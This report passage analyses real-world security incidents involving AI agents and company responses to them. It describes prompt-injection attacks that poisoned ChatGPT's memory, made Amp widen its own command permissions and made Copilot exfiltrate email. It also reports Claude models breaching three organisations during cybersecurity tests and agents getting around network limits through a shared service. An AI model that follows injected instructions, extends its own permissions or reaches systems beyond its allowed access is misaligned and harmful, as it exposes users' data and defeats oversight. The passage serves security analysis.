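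One attack exploited the memory feature in ChatGPT's Mac app, which stores facts about the user for later conversations. A hostile document or website could add an instruction to this memory that made the app send the user's subsequent conversations to the attacker. The app lacked controls to keep outside content from changing its trusted memory and to block contact with servers that the user's request didn't require.

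Another attack affected Amp, a programming agent from Sourcegraph. Amp could edit the settings file that listed the commands it could run without asking, so a prompt injection could make it extend its own permissions. Amp should have needed a person's approval to change that file. Configuring the list carefully would not have made a company safer, because the agent could still change it.

When researchers published these attacks in 2024 and 2025, indirect prompt injection had been publicly known for at least a year. Several of the products already had protections such as approval prompts. The developers had evidently heard of the danger but missed a way around their safeguards.

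All eleven attacks violated secure information flow, but this finding is less useful than it looks, because most of them were ways to steal data, and any data theft violates that principle. The principle is also hard to apply. A system that enforces it has to label data and track the labels, but a language model mixes everything it reads, so the only safe assumption is that its output carries the labels of all its inputs. After a few steps, every piece of data has every label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists this as an open research problem. Developers can protect a settings file today, but they have no ready-made way to control information flow through a model in general.

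The eleven cases are demonstrations by security researchers, not records of thefts from customers. For ten of them, the paper cites the blog of one researcher, Johann Rehberger, and it also lists that blog as an author affiliation. The cases show that these failures were possible in real products, but they depend too heavily on one person's interests to show which failures are most common.

### When AI developers' own tests went wrong

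In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations during tests. The test environment was supposed to be isolated, but it was left connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the partner that ran it, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026). The earliest case dated from April, but Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular knew about the fault until July, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). Anthropic suspended its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found the first signs of the incidents. It also promised to monitor test records more closely, improve its investigative tools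 and check partners' infrastructure more strictly, according to Hamit's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

The tests were supposed to be isolated to keep a capable model away from real systems, so ignorance of the threat can't explain this failure. The models were even told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but apparently nobody had confirmed this from inside the environment. The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident had a related cause, as the agents got around their network limits through a shared service.

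Isolation would not have prevented every such case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions an incident in which testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude internet access and it then took unauthorised actions.

These cases show that expert organisations can rely on a control that doesn't work. They are weak evidence of how often an ordinary company's assistant will do harm. Anthropic's models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, and their task was to break into simulated systems. A support assistant has a different task, and the danger there comes from strangers who write to it. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about 0.004%, but that rate can't be used to predict how an assistant will respond to the messages it receives.

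We can learn at least as much about ordinary security from the affected organisations. One of the three was a security company. Two of the three had not noticed the intrusion before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. Reuters quotes Anthropic as saying that the weaknesses included weak passwords, a well-known problem.

### Whether incidents change what companies do

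Anthropic's review is a clear example of one incident changing practice elsewhere. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face case on 21 July 2026, and Anthropic began reviewing its own records two days later, citing that disclosure as the reason. But Anthropic ran the same kind of tests, so it could hardly have dismissed the case as irrelevant, whereas a retailer that reads about a flaw in another company's assistant may well do so.

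Publicising an attack doesn't always protect even the company concerned from similar ones. In 2024 Rehberger showed that a hidden instruction in a message could make Microsoft 365 Copilot search a user's emails and put what it found into a link, which sent the data to the attacker when the user clicked. A year later, another attack on Copilot, EchoLeak, worked without a click. Microsoft had presumably blocked the first attack, but Copilot could still read a stranger's text, open private data and send information out.

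For companies in general, the main evidence is what IBM's interviewees said about their budgets. The share planning to spend more on security after their breach was 63% in the 2024 edition, 49% in 2025 and 64% in 2026. The sample is new each year, so the dip and recovery may reflect who took part. Plans to spend more on security also may not include any spending on AI.

IBM (2026) contrasts the 64% with 85% in a May 2026 follow-up, and attributes the higher figure to organisations becoming aware of the cyber capabilities of the most advanced AI models. The two figures have different bases. Of the original 602 organisations, 456 answered the follow-up, and the 85% is a share of the 356 respondents that had heard about such models.

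- Planning to spend more: 0.85 × 356 = about 303 organisations
- As a share of everyone who answered the follow-up: 303 ÷ 456 = 66%

If none of the 100 organisations that hadn't heard the news planned to spend more, the overall share planning to do so was 66%, almost the same as before, and if all of them did, it was 88%. The 356 organisations had taken part in the original study, so comparing each one's two answers would show much better whether the news changed their plans. The news was also about attackers who use AI rather than attacks on companies' own assistants.

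More than half of the organisations in the 2026 study planned to invest in AI security and governance tools after their breach, which IBM describes as an 88% increase. That is hard to reconcile with the previous edition, where 26% of those planning to spend more on security chose AI governance tools. An 88% increase on 26% gives 49%, just under half, so IBM may have widened the category or calculated the percentage from a different group of organisations.

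The controls that organisations reported did not show the same enthusiasm. Emerging Europe compares the two editions.

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| AI governance policy in place | 37% | 32% |
| Strict approval before deploying AI | 45% | 38% |
| Training for employees on AI risks | 36% | 30% |
| Regular audits for unsanctioned AI | 34% | 29% |
| Adversarial testing | 22% | 25% |

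The table does not establish that companies removed controls. The samples differ, and in the 2025 edition the last four rows were shares of the organisations that had a policy, not of all 600. If the 2026 edition used all 602 organisations as the base, comparing those rows would be meaningless. But the table also doesn't show that a year of publicised incidents led to more controls, except possibly testing.

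Grosse and colleagues found more protective measures among respondents whose systems had already been circumvented, which fits the idea that companies learn from their own bad experiences. No study seems to have recorded the permissions of companies' assistants before and after a well-known incident. Such a study would also need a comparison group of companies that the incident didn't concern, because permissions may change anyway as companies gain experience.

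### What gets into the record

Two of the organisations that Claude broke into could not have reported the intrusions. The public learned of these intrusions only because the company responsible searched its own files and published what it found, which a criminal would not have done.

IBM's study avoids part of this problem by interviewing organisations in confidence, but it can only include breaches they know about. It also leaves out very small and very large breaches. Those in the 2025 edition involved between 2,960 and 113,620 records, so the theft of the support desk's price file would be too small to include if the file listed 400 customers. The researchers believe their sample leans towards organisations with more mature security, which may both detect and prevent more breaches. These effects would shift the share of AI breaches in opposite directions.

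Incidents are hard to count even when the details are public. Anthropic described three incidents that involved six test runs and three organisations, and in one of them a program that Claude had published ran on 15 systems. A database could reasonably record one event, three or six. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), from its monitor of AI incidents, combines all three in one entry dated 1 September, a month after the disclosure. If a monitor builds its entries from news coverage, a follow-up announcement can produce a second entry for the same events. Someone who adds up the totals from several databases will count widely covered cases more than once and still miss cases that received little coverage.

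The incident's cause is harder to classify than its date. The OECD's entry, which has an AI-written summary, says the models malfunctioned and gained access because the test environments were misconfigured. Anthropic called it closer to an operational failure, since the models had wrong information about where they were. The affected organisations experienced an intrusion by an AI system that no criminal had deployed. It doesn't fit well into IBM's categories of attacks on AI and attackers using AI, or into prompt injection. OWASP's classifiers had to make similar choices for thousands of records, many of them presumably with far less detail, and poll respondents who report an "AI incident" do the classifying themselves.

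A more useful record would have separate fields for what started the event, what the system could reach, which control failed and what harm followed. In the late invoice example, a hostile email started the event, the system could reach the price file and outgoing mail, a limit on permissions was missing, and the harm was a leak. A company could then search the record by the control it lacks, whatever the attack is called.
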